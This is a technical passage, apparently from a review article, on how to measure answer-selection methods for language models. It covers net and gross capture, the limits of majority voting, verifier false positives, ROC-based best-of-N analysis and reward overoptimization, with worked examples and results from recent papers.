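A scorer's success can look very different depending on which measure is calculated from the same counts. Gross capture is the share of recoverable problems that the scorer fixes, while net capture subtracts the harms from the fixes before calculating that share. Share of the ceiling, which equals selection accuracy, is the scorer's accuracy divided by the oracle's.

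| Scorer | Share of the ceiling | Gross capture | Net capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Cross-model selector | 88% | 52% | 17% |
| Generated tests | 89% | 24% | 23% |
| Same-family selector | 90% | 59% | 30% |
| Visible tests | 96% | 69% | 69% |

Gross capture makes the same-family selector look almost as good as the visible tests because it ignores the 98 correct answers that the selector replaced with wrong ones. These losses cancel about half of the selector's 199 fixes. Gross capture can also rank scorers in the wrong order. The cross-model selector fixed more than twice as many answers as the generated tests but was less accurate overall.

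Share of the ceiling is also misleading, because it includes accuracy achievable without a scorer. Returning the first sample already reaches 86% of the oracle's accuracy, so every scorer in the table looks close to perfect. Picariello and colleagues report that their judges reached 86% of the oracle ceiling, but picking a result at random from the same pools would have reached 81%. Measured from that random baseline, the judges' net capture was 27%, and a majority vote's was about 1%.

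A high net capture on one benchmark may not carry over to another, even for closely related tasks. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reconstruct C source code from compiled programs. It drew 100 candidates per program and compared several scorers on the same pools. One runs each candidate and checks its behavior. Another picks the candidate to which the generator gave the highest probability per token. The table gives the results for models that worked from assembly code, with a random pick as the baseline for net capture.

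| | HumanEval-Decompile | ExeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 47.0% | 59.4% |
| Generator's own probability | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Running the candidates | 51.8% | 75.4% |
| Oracle | 80.4% | 75.7% |
| Net capture, generator's probability | 24% | 35% |
| Net capture, running the candidates | 14% | 98% |

Ranking the candidates by running them nearly matches the oracle on ExeBench, which supplies precise inputs and expected outputs for each function. On HumanEval-Decompile, a set of short self-contained functions, it does worse than ranking by the generator's own probabilities. Mächtle and colleagues point out that people who reverse-engineer real software rarely have input-output pairs like ExeBench's, so the 98% is weak evidence of how well the method would work on unknown malware.

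### Where model selectors lose accuracy

Hu compared a symbolic check with a majority-voting baseline on 250 hard MATH problems with three seeds, or 750 observations. When votes are counted by comparing the text of the answers, the votes for a correct answer can be split because the model has written it in two equivalent forms. Hu's check uses algebra software to group equivalent answers, then picks from the strongest group. It scored 4.67 points higher than the ordinary vote, correcting 39 wrong answers and replacing 4 correct answers with wrong ones.

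The symbolic check never tests an answer against the problem, so it is an improved form of voting. A separate scorer designed to check answers against the problem got 419 right, while voting got 420 under the same grading.

Both language-model selectors were less accurate than the ordinary vote. The same-family selector corrected 17 of the vote's errors but changed 41 of its correct answers to wrong ones, a loss of 3.20 percentage points. The cross-model selector corrected 20 errors but got 34 answers wrong that the vote had right, a loss of 1.87 points, although the 95% interval for that loss just reaches zero. Hu's counts imply that the vote got only 10 more answers right than the first sample, so the selectors also finished below the first sample, by 14 and 4 answers.

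The possible gain was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, where all five candidates gave the same answer in 87.54% of the pools. The first sample was correct in 283 of 594 observations and the oracle in 301, an oracle gap of 3.03 points. The same-family selector replaced 5 wrong answers with correct ones and 15 correct answers with wrong ones, lowering accuracy by 1.68 points. The cross-model selector fixed 6 answers and spoiled 20, lowering accuracy by 2.36 points.

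The same-family selector was about as likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one on GPQA-Diamond as on LiveCodeBench. The benchmarks differed in how many wrong answers it could fix.

| Same-family selector | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first samples | 2,089 | 283 |
| Share of those broken | 4.69% | 5.30% |
| Recoverable problems | 339 | 18 |
| Share of those it had to fix to break even | 29% | 83% |
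| Share of those it fixed | 59% | 28% |

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives a general version of this break-even point. If the baseline is correct with probability p, the share of wrong answers that a scorer fixes must exceed the share of correct answers that it breaks, multiplied by p/(1 − p). The multiplier is 3 when the baseline is 75% accurate and 19 when it is 95% accurate. At 95%, a scorer that breaks more than about 5.3% of correct answers would lower accuracy even if it fixed every wrong one. A scorer that helps a weak generator may therefore harm a more accurate one, even if it fixes and breaks answers at the same rates.

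Hu's selectors came from the generator's own family or were smaller models, so the results don't show that language models are bad selectors in general. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* gives evidence that a stronger judge can reverse the result. In its experiment, two small models wrote four solutions to each problem in a set based on MATH-500, and the candidates, prompt and decision rule stayed fixed while the checker changed. When the small models checked their own solutions, they fixed 28 of the majority vote's errors and broke 50 of its correct answers. When the much larger gpt-oss-120b checked the solutions, it fixed 59 errors and broke 1 correct answer.

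The larger model did even better when it could reason freely instead of filling in a structured form, with 99 fixes and 5 harms, for a net capture of 78% measured from the vote. Half of the problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped validate, which could have favored it, but the free-form judge also gained 9.8 points on the unaltered problems.

### Auditing a scorer before using it

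Hu recommends a small audit on problems with known answers. A developer first generates candidate pools and measures the oracle gap. If the gap is small, the audit can stop there. The developer has to use the generator and settings planned for the real system. On GPQA-Diamond, a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a gap of only 0.67 points, because even more of its pools contained five identical answers.

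Even a real gap can be hard to exploit when a system chooses among models instead of finished answers. In the geometry experiment described earlier, Cakiroglu and colleagues found that some of the five models reached the 10% threshold and others did not on 23.3% of problems. Even if the whole 11.3-point gap had been real, a system choosing a model from the question alone would have needed to pick a successful one for more than 51.8% of those problems to beat the best single model.

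A few hundred labels can show that a gap is small, but they may not show how much of it a scorer recovers. With a gap of 3 points, 100 labelled problems would include only about three recoverable ones. Even Hu's 594 observations on GPQA-Diamond give modest evidence about the same-family selector. If fixes and harms were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 15 would occur about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the three seeds reuse the same questions.

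If the gap is worth pursuing, the developer measures how often the scorer has a signal and how accurately that signal distinguishes between candidates for the same problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why correlation with reference scores is not enough to measure this. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the top-scored response captured only 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would have made over a random pick.

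Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, for example when GPT-5 and the reference both gave low scores to every response to a hard prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare pairs of responses directly in a separate test, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the captured share of the gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Hu's agreement figures also combine candidates from easy and hard problems, so they may overstate how well the tests distinguish programs within a pool.

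A scorer must be more accurate to overrule stronger evidence. On the GSM8K problems used to develop the method in *Verification Beats Voting*, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was correct 9.7% of the time. To justify overturning a three-to-one vote, a checker would have to be more than 32 times as likely to approve a correct solution as a wrong one. The ratio was 1.6 for the small models checking their own work and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b.

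The audit also has to count harms, or correct answers changed to wrong ones, directly because accuracy figures may not reveal them. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 got 191 of 200 GSM8K problems right at first, but 183 after reviewing its own answers. Reitich shows that these totals are consistent with anything from 8 harms and no fixes (wrong answers corrected) to 17 harms and 9 fixes.

Candidate order can also change a model judge's harm count. Reitich gave a judge four candidates for each of 200 GSM8K questions. The judge picked the baseline answer 79% of the time when it came first, but 28% after Reitich shuffled the same candidates. The estimated share of correct baseline answers that the judge replaced with wrong ones rose from 1.7% to 8.4%, while the share of wrong baseline answers that it replaced with correct ones rose from 25.5% to 34.9%. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.0%,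 a difference of only five questions. An audit that always lists the baseline first could therefore make a judge look much safer than it would be with the candidates in another order.

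## Why majority voting stops improving as samples are added

Unlike a model judge, a majority vote isn't affected by the order of the candidates, because no model reads them. Software extracts the final answer from each sample, counts matching answers, and returns the most common one. Papers often call this self-consistency. Strictly speaking, it is a plurality vote, since the winner needs more votes than any other answer but not more than half.

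Majority voting uses only how often each answer appears. It doesn't check the answers against the problem, so 121 won the vote in the remainder puzzle after two candidates made the same mistake. Extra samples give a better estimate of how often the model produces each answer, but they don't change those frequencies.

### The limit and its proof

Suppose that, on one problem, the model's most common answer is more probable than the runner-up by a margin d.

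- As the number of independent samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. This is the law of large numbers.
- Once every share is within d/2 of its probability, the most common answer has the most votes.
- The chance that the vote returns this answer therefore tends to 100%. If the answer is correct, so does the vote's accuracy on the problem. If it is wrong, the vote's accuracy tends to zero.

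As samples are added, the average accuracy of majority voting on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer is correct. Bay and Yearick prove a version of this result, as do Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) in *Inference Scaling Laws*. Wu, Sun and colleagues add that the expected distance from the limit shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that if a correct and a wrong answer tie for most probable, each wins half the time.

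*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) shows that the number of samples needed to resolve a margin of d grows roughly as 1/d², so halving the margin takes about four times as many.

In this example, a model answers each of two problems correctly 30% of the time. On problem A, it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, and the remaining 30% of samples are spread over other wrong answers that rarely repeat. On problem B, it gives each of fourteen wrong answers 5% of the time. With k samples, coverage is 1 − 0.7^k on both problems. Majority voting breaks ties at random.

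| Samples | Coverage, A and B | Vote's accuracy, A | Vote's accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 99.92% | 29% | 88% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | over 99.99% | 0.4% | over 99.9% |

An oracle ranker would almost certainly solve both problems with 20 samples. On problem A, majority voting over 20 samples is no better than taking a single sample, and it gets worse as more samples are added. On problem B, the correct answer wins with well under half the votes because the model's wrong answers differ from one another.

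When most responses are wrong, majority voting can still pick the correct answer, but it can also fail. Both outcomes occur in data that Komiyama and colleagues collected on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. On one problem, GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct answer in only 17 of 85 responses, but that was still the most common answer. On another, Phi-4-reasoning gave the correct answer, 237, in 45 of 160 responses, but 60671 was more common. AIME answers are always whole numbers below 1,000, so a range check would have excluded 60671.

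### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

A benchmark usually contains problems of both kinds, and the vote may settle at different speeds on each. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, and the model is right 90% of the time on half the problems and 45% of the time on the other half. Average accuracy is 67.5% with one sample and rises to 69.9% with five votes, because the easier half improves quickly. It falls to about 58% with 101 votes and approaches 50% as more are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) analyses such curves for two-answer problems and finds that some mixtures of difficulty make accuracy change direction infinitely many times.

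*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy on most GPQA-Diamond problems for two small models, 56.6% of problems for one and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy need not fall, because a problem that the model gets right 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one that it gets right 40% of the time can gain up to 60 if the correct answer is the most common. An oracle that chose the best number of votes for each problem, from 1 to 64, scored 14 to 17 points above a single sample on the data used to choose those numbers. Two rules that chose the number using agreement and entropy, without the correct answers, scored within 0.2 points of always using 64 votes.

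### Measurements on older models

Bay and Yearick compared majority voting with coverage on sampling logs that other researchers had released. The GSM8K rows use up to 10,000 samples per problem, and the MATH-500 row uses 256.

| Benchmark and model | Single sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93% | 97% | 100% |
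| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On MATH-500, majority-vote accuracy barely changed after about 64 samples, while coverage kept rising. The model's answers were too concentrated for more votes to matter much. On a typical problem, the 256 samples were about as varied as if spread evenly over 13 answers. This concentration also explains why majority voting plateaued in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

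Majority voting solved 45% of the MATH-500 problems, but the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of them. More than half of the problems that voting solved were therefore like B above, where the correct answer won because the wrong answers were scattered.

### Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models score much higher, but majority voting still falls short of coverage on difficult problems. Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 problems from 2025 and 2026 mathematics contests in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*. The AIME rows below come from Komiyama and colleagues' response counts, with the limit of majority voting estimated from all the responses.

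| Models and problems | Responses per problem | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, 150 contest problems | 16 | 78.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 85 | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2025 | 160 | 83.3% | 96.7% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the gaps in the last two rows are two and four problems, respectively. In the larger test, the pool contained a correct answer for 43% of the wrong majority votes (95% interval 32% to 56%). A better selector could not have corrected the rest, because their pools contained no correct answer.

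The gap also varies between benchmarks for the same model. With five samples from GPT-OSS-20B, Komiyama and colleagues measured 95.3% for the vote and 95.6% for a perfect selector on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, they measured 70.1% and 86.0%, although lucky guesses on four-option questions inflate the second figure.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports a similar gap for the larger gpt-oss-120b on AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems. Confidence-weighted voting over eight attempts solved an average of 39.3 problems across 21 runs, and 42 in the best run. The organisers estimated that the model would solve about 45.5 problems in the private set at least once in 20 attempts, and about 49 at least once in 100. Nitarach attributes the difference to selection, but some of it must come from comparing eight attempts with 20.

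Reasoning affects voting in two opposite ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with the same weights and reasoning mode on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Matching errors are harder to outvote, but reasoning also left fewer problems on which a wrong answer could win the vote. Averaged over the comparisons, the share of problems with under half the samples correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Across eight models on MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors whether or not the models reasoned.

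### Changing the answers instead of adding votes

The limit depends on the model's answer frequencies, so raising it requires changing them. Ma and Zhang drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the original winner only if at least five agreed on a different answer. Accuracy rose by 0.74 points. When they required seven to agree, no answer changed. They then had the model write eight programs to compute the answer and ran them. Requiring six programs to agree raised accuracy by 2.59 points without replacing any correct winners. They caution that the experiment doesn't establish that running the programs caused the gain.

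Varying the prompts doesn't necessarily help. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that varied prompts can raise coverage and still lower the vote's accuracy if they make a wrong answer more likely than the correct one. Nitarach tried three mixtures of prompting strategies and scored 40, 40 and 38, about the same as the 39.3 average with a single prompt.

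Mixing models can help when they make different mistakes. A 70:30 mixture of GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning raised the majority-voting limit on AIME 2025 from 90.0% to 93.3%, or one more problem. Komiyama and colleagues also fitted weights for 165 three-model mixtures on the 2024 contest and tested them on the 2025 contest. Of these, 106 matched or beat their strongest member, so mixing did not reliably help on new problems.

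If the model and prompt stay the same, the sensible response to the limit is to stop sampling once the winner is clear. Komiyama and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500. An average of about three samples per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed ten-sample vote, and about ten matched a fixed 100-sample vote.

### Weighted voting

Weighted voting adds up the reward-model scores of the samples that give each answer, instead of counting those samples, and picks the answer with the highest total. With many samples, an answer's total is proportional to its frequency multiplied by its average score, and Wu and colleagues prove that the vote settles on the answer with the largest product.

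On problem A, the common wrong answer appears a third more often than the correct one, so correct solutions must score more than a third higher on average for the correct answer to win. If correct solutions average 0.8 and the common wrong ones average 0.5, the products of frequency and average score are 0.24 and 0.20, and the correct answer wins. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.7, the products are 0.24 and 0.28, and the correct answer loses however many samples the system draws.

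Wu and colleagues argue informally that weighting raises the limit whenever the reward model is better than random, and weighted voting consistently beat plain voting in their experiments. But the 0.8 and 0.7 case shows that a reward model can score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones, though not by enough to change the result.

Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that even perfectly accurate scores may not be enough if wrong answers earn partial credit. Suppose a correct answer has a frequency of 15% and a score of 1, while a half-right answer has a frequency of 40% and a score of 0.5. Multiplying frequency by score gives 0.15 and 0.20, so the half-right answer wins. Returning the highest-scoring candidate would have chosen the correct answer here.

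Some systems weight each vote by the generator's own confidence, which avoids running a reward model. Althoubi compared seven such methods with a plain vote, using eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement. The weighted and plain votes had the same outcome 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. These results are for eight samples per problem and don't cover methods that discard low-confidence samples before voting.

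### Filtering by frequency before scoring

When a correct answer loses a vote, it is often the runner-up. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) drew 24 samples per GSM8K problem from Qwen3-4B. The majority vote was right 94.5% of the time. A perfect choice between the two most common answers would have been right 97.3% of the time, and adding the third would have raised that only to 97.9%. On those problems, a selector could ignore rare answers and lose little accuracy.

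Best-of-Majority, the method that Di and colleagues propose, uses frequency to decide which answers the reward model may choose from:

- Sample many solutions and group the answers that are mathematically equivalent.
- Discard every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold.
- Return the remaining answer with the highest average reward.

The filter is there because reward models tend to be less reliable on unusual outputs, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one that is badly overrated. On problem A, a threshold of 20% would leave only the correct answer and its 40% rival. Average rewards of 0.8 for the correct answer and 0.7 for the rival would then be enough to pick the correct one, although weighted voting fails with the same scores.

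Di and colleagues tested the method on MATH-500 with 500 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest reward, no filter | 83.6% |
| Majority vote | 86.4% |
| Best-of-Majority, answer appears at least 2 times | 86.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, at least 3 times | 86.8% |
| Best-of-Majority, at least 4 times | 86.6% |
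| Best-of-Majority, at least 6 times | 86.6% |
| Best-of-Majority, at least 8 times | 87.4% |

Removing rare answers clearly helped the reward model, but its advantage over a plain vote was much smaller than that gain, at most five problems out of 500. With the loosest filter, it did slightly worse than the vote.

Choosing the threshold is difficult because a correct answer below it can never win. The paper's guarantee uses a threshold equal to three-quarters of the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and nobody knows that probability for a new problem. With that threshold and enough samples, the remaining error depends on how accurate the reward model is and how rare the correct answer is. This error doesn't grow with more samples, unlike the best-of-N error in the paper's worst case.

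### Tasks with no repeated answers

All these methods need answers that can match. Numbers and multiple-choice letters usually can, although software has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same. Free-form code seldom matches exactly, because two correct programs can differ in variable names, structure or algorithm. Essays, summaries, emails and written proofs have the same problem. If all 100 candidates are different, each gets one vote, and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. If that rule picks the earliest candidate, the result is the first sample, and the other 99 have no effect.

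Developers can sometimes vote on programs by running them on the same inputs and grouping those with identical outputs, but the programs in the largest group may share a bug. For prose, Cai and colleagues point to Universal Self-Consistency, in which the model selects among the candidates. This replaces the count with a model's judgment, so it can make the selection errors described in the previous section.

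## How wrong answers get past tests and learned scorers

A verifier checks each candidate separately, so it can work even when no two programs or proofs match. But if it accepts some wrong candidates, there are more of them for it to accept in a larger pool.

### The false-positive formula

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, and a verifier accepts correct candidates at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. The system draws N independent candidates and returns one at random from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

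- A candidate is correct and accepted with probability tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p).
- The verifier therefore accepts any one candidate with probability tp + f(1 − p), and at least one of N with probability 1 − (1 − tp − f(1 − p))^N.
- An accepted candidate is correct with probability tp / (tp + f(1 − p)), however many others the verifier accepts.

The system succeeds if the verifier accepts something and the candidate it returns is correct:

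success = [tp / (tp + f(1 − p))] × [1 − (1 − tp − f(1 − p))^N]

Iyengar (2026) proves this formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, along with a version for candidates from several models. The fraction on the left is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Precision doesn't depend on N, so more samples only raise the chance that the verifier accepts something, and the success rate on a problem can approach the precision but not exceed it.

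The table shows a hard problem with p = 0.05 and a verifier with t = 0.9.

| Samples | Coverage | Success, f = 0 | Success, f = 0.01 | Success, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.369 | 0.354 | 0.302 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.823 | 0.486 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.826 | 0.486 |

On a problem where wrong answers outnumber correct ones by 19 to 1, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05) accepts 45 correct answers and about 48 wrong ones out of 1,000 candidates. The success rate therefore stays below 0.49 however many samples are drawn, even though 100 samples almost always include a correct answer.

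When a verifier accepts a candidate, the candidate's odds of being correct are multiplied by t/f, where t is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Here that ratio is 18. If the odds start at 1 to 19, reaching 90% precision would take a ratio of 171, so f would have to be about 0.005. On harder problems, fewer candidates are correct, so f must be lower still to reach the same precision.

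Rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones, because a system can usually make up for it with more samples. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) compared these errors when many problems share one budget of attempts. Using a related model's past results to decide which unsolved problem to try next raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain remained when the verifier wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. Most of the learned reward models that Bae tested on hard problems barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

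If a system draws only one sample, though, wrongly rejecting it leaves nothing to submit. Iyengar reanalysed the patches that a software agent wrote for SWE-bench Verified. A single patch resolved the issue 32.5% of the time, but discarding patches that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5 cut this to 25.1%.

A developer can estimate the limit before generating a large pool of answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as verifiers, and let each solver retry up to ten times until the verifier accepted. It used a single round of verification to calculate an estimate called verifier gain, which predicted how much accuracy improved with retries. The estimate correlated much more strongly with the measured improvement at ten attempts than at three, as expected, because it estimates where accuracy levels off.

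### Tests that miss bugs

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often a program that passes its tests is wrong. They used HumanEval's own tests as the verifier and the larger test suite in HumanEval+, an extended version, as the ground truth. For each task, they collected at least 200 programs from each model, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o.

One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer, which would turn 2.5 into 2. The program passed the original tests because they contain only whole numbers, but it failed the extended tests.

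Programs written by weaker models were more likely to be wrong even when they passed the tests. For many of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single sample, so they could not have matched one call to GPT-4o with any number of samples. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

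Stroebl and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of passing programs that are wrong. This differs from f, the share of wrong programs that pass, and the two can move in opposite directions. Iyengar calculated f from the same samples for 17 models and found that it rose with the model's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but f is a different quantity from the rate Stroebl and colleagues defined.

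Both results can hold because strong models write few wrong programs, even if the tests miss a larger share of them. If the tests accept every correct program, a model that is right 10% of the time and has f = 1.5% would have a precision of 88%, while one that is right 85% of the time and has f = 31% would have 95%.

### When wrong answers carry a cost

In practice, a program with a hidden bug can be worse than no program, but benchmarks usually score a wrong answer the same as no answer. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct program a reward of 1, no program a reward of 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests a penalty between 0 and 8. They shuffled each model's 200 samples per task 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for each maximum number of attempts.

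With no penalty, extra attempts can only help. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though sampling itself was free. Stroebl and colleagues often found a best number below 10 across their experiments, but it was much higher for some models when the penalty was small. They could not explain why the models differed so much.

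The optimal number of attempts is low because the problems that remain after a few attempts are mostly hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two kinds of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks | 58% | 42% |
| A program is correct | 87% | 13% |
| A program is wrong but passes | 3.25% | 21.75% |
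| No program has passed after one attempt | 9.75% | 65.25% |

After one failed attempt, 83% of the unsolved tasks are hard, and after two, 97% are. On a hard task, the next program is more likely to be a false positive than a correct answer. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the average value of an attempt is +0.449 for the first, +0.023 for the second and −0.011 for the third, so the system should stop after two. If the penalty is ten times the reward, even the first attempt has a negative average value, so the system should make no attempts.

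Most of these generators date from before 2025, and the results for newer ones come from other benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, where Qwen3.6-35B's first program was correct in 72% of pools, Hu's visible tests missed an available correct program in only 3.6% of pools. The formula suggests why a more accurate generator suffers less. When 72% of programs are correct, a test suite that accepts all of those and 30% of the wrong ones has a precision of 90%. On a problem that the generator solves only 5% of the time, the same tests would have a precision of 15%. A newer model can therefore still have the same difficulty as older ones on its hardest problems.

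### From random pairs to large pools

A developer can use a reward model to accept or reject answers by setting a threshold on its score, but the right threshold depends on the generator. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong MATH-500 answers by two Llama models. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's, because the larger model's answers received higher scores in general. When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is about what chance would produce.

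Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring answer, so it needs no threshold. Developers often test a reward model for best-of-N by giving it random pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and counting how often it scores the correct one higher. This pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to how well the model selects from a large pool, where a correct answer must score higher than every wrong one.

Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the average correct answer scores 2.33 standard deviations higher than the average wrong one. The pairwise accuracy is then 95%. The next table gives the chance that a single correct answer has the highest score in a pool.

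| Wrong answers in the pool | Correct answer scores highest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 9 | 77% |
| 99 | 44% |
| 999 | 19% |

The scorer doesn't get worse as the pool grows. A typical wrong answer scores far below a typical correct one, but the highest-scoring of 99 wrong answers is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the wrong answers' average. Best-of-N depends on these extreme scores, which random pairs of answers rarely include.

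In this example, the pool always contains one correct answer. If the model instead had a fixed success rate, a larger pool would contain more correct answers, and with these curves accuracy would eventually approach 100%, because correct answers increasingly outnumber wrong ones at the highest scores. Real scorers may not have this property.

### What the ROC curve determines

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every trade-off a scorer offers between t, the share of correct answers that pass, and f, the share of wrong answers that pass. Each point on the curve corresponds to a threshold, with f on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical axis. A threshold that nothing passes gives the bottom-left corner, and one that everything passes gives the top-right corner. A perfect scorer's curve goes straight up the left side, because the scorer can accept every correct answer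 without accepting a wrong one.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on a single problem, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on the scorer's ROC curve and the model's success rate p. With two candidates, the curve affects accuracy only through the area under it, which equals the scorer's pairwise accuracy A. The accuracy is then p² + 2p(1 − p)A, because the system succeeds if both candidates are correct, or if only one is correct and the scorer prefers it.

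As the pool grows, accuracy increasingly depends on the bottom-left corner of the curve, where only the highest scores pass. If the curve has slope m there, best-of-N accuracy approaches mp / (mp + 1 − p), the earlier expression for precision with m in place of t/f. If the scorer can accept some correct answers without accepting any wrong ones, the limit is 100%.

Three simple verifiers show how much information the area can leave out. Each scores accepted answers 1 and rejected answers 0, and the system breaks ties at random. The model is correct 5% of the time.

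| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-2 | Limit for large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | 92.5% | 9.0% | 100% |
| 90% | 5% | 92.5% | 9.0% | 48.6% |
| 100% | 15% | 92.5% | 9.0% | 26.0% |

The difference t − f, known as Youden's index, is also 0.85 for all three. A theorem in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* by Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) implies that if a system resamples until the verifier accepts, its eventual gain over a single sample is p(1 − p)(t − f) divided by the share of all candidates that the verifier accepts. That share is about 4%, 9% and 19% in the three rows, so the strictest verifier gives the largest gain.

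Rejection sampling draws one candidate at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a chosen threshold. Dorner and colleagues compare it with best-of-N and report two main results.

If the scorer's ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score always indicates a higher chance of being correct, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. The two methods approach the same accuracy as the number of samples grows. Rejection sampling can do better because it stops as soon as it finds a good candidate, which leaves more samples for runs where the early candidates are bad. With a perfect scorer and a model that is right half the time, it needs two samples on average and is always right, while best-of-2 is right 75% of the time. Best-of-N is easier to use because it can generate all its candidates at once and the developer knows the number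 of samples in advance.

The other result is that accuracy with a few samples does not determine either method's accuracy with many. Accuracy in small pools depends mostly on the overall shape of the scorer's curve, while accuracy in large pools depends mostly on its bottom-left corner, and two scorers can match on one and differ on the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for almost any best-of-N accuracies observed up to a given pool size, accuracy could still rise to 100% or fall to zero as the pool grows. If the scorer's curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall to zero but could still rise to 100%.

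They tested these predictions with Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and as verifiers that scored each answer from 0 to 10. On one GSM8K problem, best-of-N had almost the same accuracy with every verifier up to three samples, but the accuracies diverged with more samples. Across the GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at small budgets but differed at larger ones. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, rejection sampling beat best-of-N at small budgets, and the difference vanished as the budget grew.

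A pilot study with four samples per problem therefore gives little idea of how a reward model will perform with 400. To find out, a developer has to run the model on enough wrong answers to see the highest scores it gives them.

### Reward overoptimization

In the cases so far, a larger pool has at worst stopped improving accuracy, but it can also lower accuracy if a scorer gives its highest scores to a rare kind of wrong answer. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are correct and a reward model scores them 0.9. Another 94% are wrong and score 0, and the remaining 1% are wrong but score 1.0, perhaps because they are long and confident.

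The pairwise accuracy of this scorer is almost 99%. Best-of-N succeeds only if the pool contains a correct answer and no overrated one.

| Samples | Coverage | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 35 | 83% | 59% |
| 100 | 99% | 36% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

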